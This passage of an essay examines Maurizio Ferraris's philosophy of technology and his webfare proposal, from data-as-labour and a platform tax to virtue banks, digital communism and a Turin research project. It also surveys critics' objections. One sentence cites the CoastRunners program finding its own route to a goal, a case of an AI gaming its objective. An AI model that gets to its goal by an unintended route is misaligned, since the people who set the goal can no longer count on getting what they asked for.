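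The change means Ferraris has to explain why a performance that would count as intelligent in a person doesn't count in a machine. On his earlier view, he could accept without difficulty that machines might beat people at any mental task. His answer relies on the body, the subject of his 2025 book *La pelle* ("The Skin"). In *Salvare la pelle*, a review of the book, Fedriga describes the human being as the boundary of a sensitive body, which faces inward to the organism and, with the help of tools, outward to the world. In *Archeologia dello spirito*, Ferraris holds that the interaction between the skin and a technical device, whether a stick or a smartwatch, is what is deepest in humans.

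The human is still the misfit animal here, but the emphasis on skin improves the argument, because a body that can be hurt explains purposes better than death alone does. Ferraris seems not to have changed his mind about machine takeover. According to Russo's *Pensare con la pelle* (2025), the book presents artificial intelligence as iteration and storage, without intentionality, purpose or autonomy, and locates the real challenge in the ecological and anthropological effects of accumulating technology. Ferraris may be right about purpose, at least in his sense of the word. But it is harder to deny autonomy to a program that can find its own way to a goal, as the one playing *CoastRunners* did, unless autonomy means having needs of one's own.

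## Webfare and the debate about it, 2021 to 2026

If machines would be pointless without people's needs, people have some claim on whoever owns the machines. In the last part of *Documanità*, Ferraris tries to make that claim a financial one. He gives the argument in the titles of three consecutive subsections: what leaves a record has value, what has value is labour, and labour must have recognition. By this reasoning, the platform's log of the late-night search for a pharmacy has value, so the person who searched has worked and the platform owes them something for it.

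Ferraris's slogan about online services is that if it's free, you are the producer. Giacomini and Taddio (2021) quote it with approval in *Maurizio Ferraris. Documanità*. Ferraris thinks the common saying that if you aren't paying, you are the product, is false. The difference matters to him because a producer, unlike a product, can ask for payment. His slogan also suits his dislike of any politics in which people count only as victims. In a December 2022 essay, he writes that nobody helps migrants or delivery riders by pitying them.

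The first step of the argument, that recordings have value, is fairly safe. Most of what phones record will never earn anyone money, and Ferraris allows for this by calling every recording actual or potential capital. Taken together, the records are clearly valuable. The step from value to labour is much weaker.

### Is sleeping a job?

Pezzano (2020) points out that if whatever yields surplus value is labour, then someone scrolling through TikTok is working, and so is someone who is bored or asleep, provided that a device records it. He thinks that to be consistent we have to take this seriously, and that we can at most discuss whether some kinds of work are more useful than others.

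But one could just as well stay consistent by giving up the premise. The medical records of someone with a rare disease may be very valuable to a drug company, but being ill is not work. Work normally involves doing something for somebody else, or at least something one would not otherwise have done, and a sleeper whose watch counts his breaths does neither.

Ferraris has better examples, several of which Fossati Levi reports. People assemble their own furniture at the weekend, which saves the manufacturer money, and review restaurants where they have just eaten. Ferraris thinks they feel tired without knowing why because they don't know that they are working and partly hide it from themselves. These examples are convincing because the customer does what a fitter or a critic would otherwise be paid to do. However, the furniture buyer has already been paid through a lower price, and nobody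 is paid to sleep outside a sleep laboratory. So the argument covers some of what platforms record, but probably not most of it.

Fossati Levi compares Ferraris's picture with that of the German philosopher Theodor Adorno, who held that capital governs people's leisure as well as their working hours, so that they serve it both as workers and as consumers. The two descriptions are close, but Adorno was describing domination, while Ferraris sees consumption as noble and wants it to earn people an income. The comparison also raises a problem that Fossati Levi doesn't pursue. Adorno and his co-author Max Horkheimer thought that the culture industry organised people's needs in advance. If platforms do the same, they partly create the needs that Ferraris counts as the users' contribution, which makes those needs a weaker basis for a claim against the platforms. Ferraris would presumably answer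 that tools have always created new needs, and that these needs are still our own.

Ferraris himself has become less sure that "labour" is the right word. In December 2022 he still wanted to compensate people, though not with money, "for the work they do as data producers". In the 2023 text of his webfare manifesto, he asks whether "work" is a suitable name for something people can do without moving, and answers that it is, for the moment. According to the media page of Webfare, a research project based on his proposal, he told the newspaper *La Stampa* in November 2025 that people's activity on the web is mainly consumption and not work.

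That removes the middle step of the argument, though the proposal may not need it. Governments collect royalties from oil companies even though citizens did no work to create the oil. Webfare could be defended in a similar way, on the grounds that platforms profit from something that belongs to everybody. Ferraris now says something close to this when he calls the data "the heritage of humanity".

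Even if users do work, the platforms do some of it too. Pezzano describes data as a raw material that the platforms refine. Ferraris has moved towards this view. He wrote in 2022 that it would be unfair to deprive platforms of the data, because they had invested in research and recognized the data's value first. In the manifesto he says that the value depends equally on the people who act and on the platforms that intercept and interpret what they do.

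Without users there would be no records, and without a platform nobody could use them, so "equally" can't be a measurement of how much of the value comes from each. It does follow that users have a stronger claim together than separately. A search engine company would never notice losing one user, but it would have no business left if it lost them all.

### The tax proposed in 2021

The book's proposal fits this conclusion. In a passage that Fossati Levi quotes, Ferraris says that the platforms must pay, but by transferring money to the European Union for webfare rather than by paying each user a wage. The money would support consumption, education and invention, which he believes distinguish humans from automata.

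Support for consumption would let people buy what the machines make. Education matters most to Ferraris. He points out that Socrates never did any productive work, and that Keynes, who worried about how other people would fill their free time, easily filled his own with reading, conferences, dancing and flirting. Ferraris would like everyone to live like that eventually. Invention, which Giacomini and Taddio explain as the human capacity for self-creation, is the least secure item on the list, because machines now invent things too.

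Giacomini and Taddio give a good reason for providing services as well as cash. Besides income inequality, they worry about the gap between people with secure jobs or generous pensions and those who are self-employed in name only, and about the gap between people with the education to cope with technological change and those without it, some of whom have good incomes. Cash would do little to make up for a lack of education. The reviewers also share Ferraris's wish to keep the platforms going, and compare them to a horse that we should tame rather than shoot, since otherwise we would have to walk. Ferraris borrows a remark from the Austrian statesman Metternich to warn the platforms that abuses of power cause revolutions, and the users that revolutions are worse than any abuse.

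Pezzano is less impressed by the tax. He notes that people had been discussing taxes on the web giants for years, and that Ferraris doesn't say how to deal with multinationals headquartered elsewhere or which institution would be responsible for the tax. He finds the originality in the new concepts of labour and data, although the concept of labour is the weakest part of the argument.

The main alternative is to pay people individually. The American computer scientist Jaron Lanier proposed this in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), which Ferraris cites in a footnote. Lanier wanted computer networks to record where each piece of data came from and pay its source a tiny sum whenever the data helped someone make money. A translator whose sentences had gone into a translation program would keep receiving payments as long as the program used them.

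Lanier's scheme suits identifiable authors like the translator better than people who leave only search logs, whose individual contributions nobody can trace. It would also pay the most to people whose data earns the most, while Ferraris wants to pay according to need. In the manifesto he calls selling one's own data an "individualistic solution" and prefers to pool the proceeds. But if using the web were labour, something like Lanier's scheme would follow naturally, because workers generally expect their own wages. Ferraris's preference for paying according to need makes more sense if the data is a common heritage.

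The size of the sums is another reason for pooling. Ferraris puts the European digital data economy at 94 billion euros in 2019. If, for illustration, the European Union took 10 per cent of that, it would have 9.4 billion euros, or about 21 euros a year for each of its roughly 450 million inhabitants. If it spent the money only on the neediest 5 per cent, each would get nearly 420 euros. The real yield could be higher, because the market has grown since 2019, or lower, because the figure describes a whole market and not the platforms' profits. For most people, 21 euros would make no difference. A few hundred euros could pay for a training course, but it would not support someone who had lost their job to automation.

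### From a tax to a bank

By the end of 2022 Ferraris had shifted his emphasis from a tax to what he called "alternative capitalisation", in which institutions other than the platforms would make money from the same data. One of his reasons is that nobody knows what the data is worth. If an airline fills its planes by using data on how passengers behave, it negotiates the price of that data privately, so a government has no market price on which to base a tax. A government could still tax turnover, as France began to do in 2019 and Italy in 2020, but such a tax doesn't depend on what the users' data is worth.

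The manifesto, published as a book in 2024, replaces the European Union with what Ferraris calls a "virtue bank", which can be an actual bank, a hospital, a university or a cooperative. A customer authorises it to ask the platforms for her data. European data protection law gives her a right to the data she has provided, and Ferraris says that since March 2022 she can also get the automatic record of what she did. He is presumably referring to the Digital Markets Act, which the European institutions agreed on that month. The bank combines this data with her account data, interprets it and sells the results. It also charges the platforms for permission to keep using her data. It spends the proceeds on services, support and training for people in difficulty, because each customer would receive only a modest sum if the money were divided among them.

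His most concrete example is a healthcare company that could combine its patients' medical records with data from their phones and find correlations that neither source would reveal alone. Ferraris says that such companies generally give their findings to the pharmaceutical industry for free, and that selling them would help pay for the care of an ageing population.

This has an advantage over older ways of socialising wealth. A user who asks for a copy of her data takes nothing away from the platform, whereas workers who take over a factory deprive its owner of it. Ferraris adds that the scheme doesn't need formal political support; a tax on American platforms needs a great deal. In August 2025 he asked in the *Corriere della Sera* how a union of 450 million people could have ended up on its knees on a golf course in Scotland, alluding to that summer's trade deal with the United States.

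It is less clear why the platforms would pay. They already have permission to use the data, because people click "accept" without reading the terms. A virtue bank could charge for permission only if its customers were ready to withdraw it together. Ferraris's slogan "Consumers of the world unite!" therefore has a serious point, but he says little about how to organise a collective withdrawal.

A bank would also have far fewer records to compare than a platform with billions of users. Ferraris replies that a bank knows who its customers are and has orderly data about them, so it can learn more from fewer records. This is plausible for a hospital that wants to know whether its heart patients go for walks, but less so for advertising, where the platforms make much of their money.

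Another problem is Ferraris's claim that the data of the poor is worth more than the data of the rich because it is closer to the average. That may be true for a health service or a bus company, but advertisers usually pay more to reach people who have money to spend. Ferraris also expects data about people's consumption to provide the capital that lets them keep consuming once they have lost their jobs to automation. But the price companies will pay for data about shoppers depends partly on how much those shoppers can spend, so much of this capital would lose value just when people needed it.

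The new design also changes the moral argument. In 2021 the argument was that platforms owed users something for their labour. In the manifesto, customers who already have an income voluntarily give up their share for those who have none. The idea is attractive, but it resembles charity more than payment for work, and Ferraris compares people's motives for sharing information with those of Italians who assign 0.8 per cent of their income tax to a church or to the state.

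Persichetti and Santalucia had objected in 2021 that taxing the platforms leaves open who owns the data, and whether it is private property or a common good. They also thought that webfare had come too late, did little about the unequal power of platforms and users, and offered intellectuals a comfort zone. The virtue bank is a partial answer, because it gives people other than the platforms a usable copy of the data. Loi (2020) had already argued for a data equivalent of the American philosopher John Rawls's "property-owning democracy", in which no small section of society controls most of the productive assets. Loi's proposal addresses ownership more directly than Ferraris's tax did. However, neither a tax nor a second copy of the data would give users a say in how a platform designs its services.

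Díaz Perojo (2025), in *Reseña crítica de "El Manifiesto del Webfare"*, makes a similar complaint about the manifesto. He admires its philosophy, including the shift from merit to need, but considers the virtue banks more a provocative intuition than a detailed or legally viable plan. He also thinks that Ferraris underestimates the hold of the platforms, and that calling every activity labour blurs the difference between exploiting people and letting them take part. The last point is a good one, because a factory worker can point to a twelve-hour shift or a low wage as exploitation, but if watching a film is labour in the same sense, it is hard to say what better conditions would be. His legal criticism is somewhat too harsh, since the right to obtain one's data exists and the scheme makes sensible use of it.

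There are few reviews in English, and most of the available material comes from Ferraris or people who work with him. Ferraris makes the case himself in *The internet is broken, here's how to fix it*, and the preface to a 2024 edition of his work is by his translator, Ana Ilievska. She compares him with the Japanese philosopher Kohei Saito, who reads Marx as an advocate of "degrowth", while Ferraris wants more growth and more capital in better hands. She also imagines Immanuel Kant, known for his punctual daily walks, carrying an iPhone. His steps could be compared with those of Hegel and Fichte, and someone could sell a manual on how to walk like a philosopher. The example works slightly against her, because nobody would buy the manual if Kant had not also written his books.

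### Digital communism and the Turin project

In 2025 Ferraris gave the idea a more provocative name in *Comunismo digitale* ("Digital Communism"). He argues that Europe could share out the value of people's data, as he thinks China does, without giving up the freedom that Americans have. The name got him a good deal of attention in the Italian press, although few people would recognise the proposal as communism. He told *La Stampa* that he dreamed of a communism without expropriation or violence. Stefano Da Empoli accurately described the plan in the Italian *HuffPost* as a voluntary scheme in which people donate their data and most of the proceeds go to social purposes.

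Italy's Ministry of University and Research has given 1.53 million euros to a project meant to put webfare into practice. Ferraris directs it with Tania Cerquitelli, a computer scientist at the Politecnico di Torino. *Web Fairness and Resilience (WEBFARE)*, an entry in the University of Turin's register of projects, dates the project from September 2025 to August 2028, lists the Politecnico as the lead, and allots only 38,238 euros to the university. Ferraris and Cerquitelli's *WEBFARE (FISA 2022)* dates it from April 2024 to April 2027 and names Cassa Centrale Banca, a large cooperative bank, as a partner. The bank's agreement to work on the idea partly answers Díaz Perojo's complaint.

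The project's priorities differ slightly from the book's. Webfare (2026) lists pensions, healthcare and education as the services to fund, so it names only education from the original three aims. This is probably wise, because it is easier to direct money to pensions than to "invention". According to Webfare's *Your social value*, the project also works with Italy's social security institute and finance ministry. It is still building its data collection platform, which is meant to let users trace the source of each piece of information.

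One planned service is "alternative credit scoring" for people in insecure jobs. Someone who has worked for years on short contracts may be able to repay a loan but have no payslips to prove it, and other data could help. But a credit score concerns a particular person, whereas Ferraris says profiling is limited to general types. If the data could also count against applicants, many of the people webfare is supposed to help would have good reason not to share theirs.

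The ministry's research grant is the closest thing to an official response so far. The transfer from the platforms to the European Union that Ferraris proposed in 2021 is still only a proposal.
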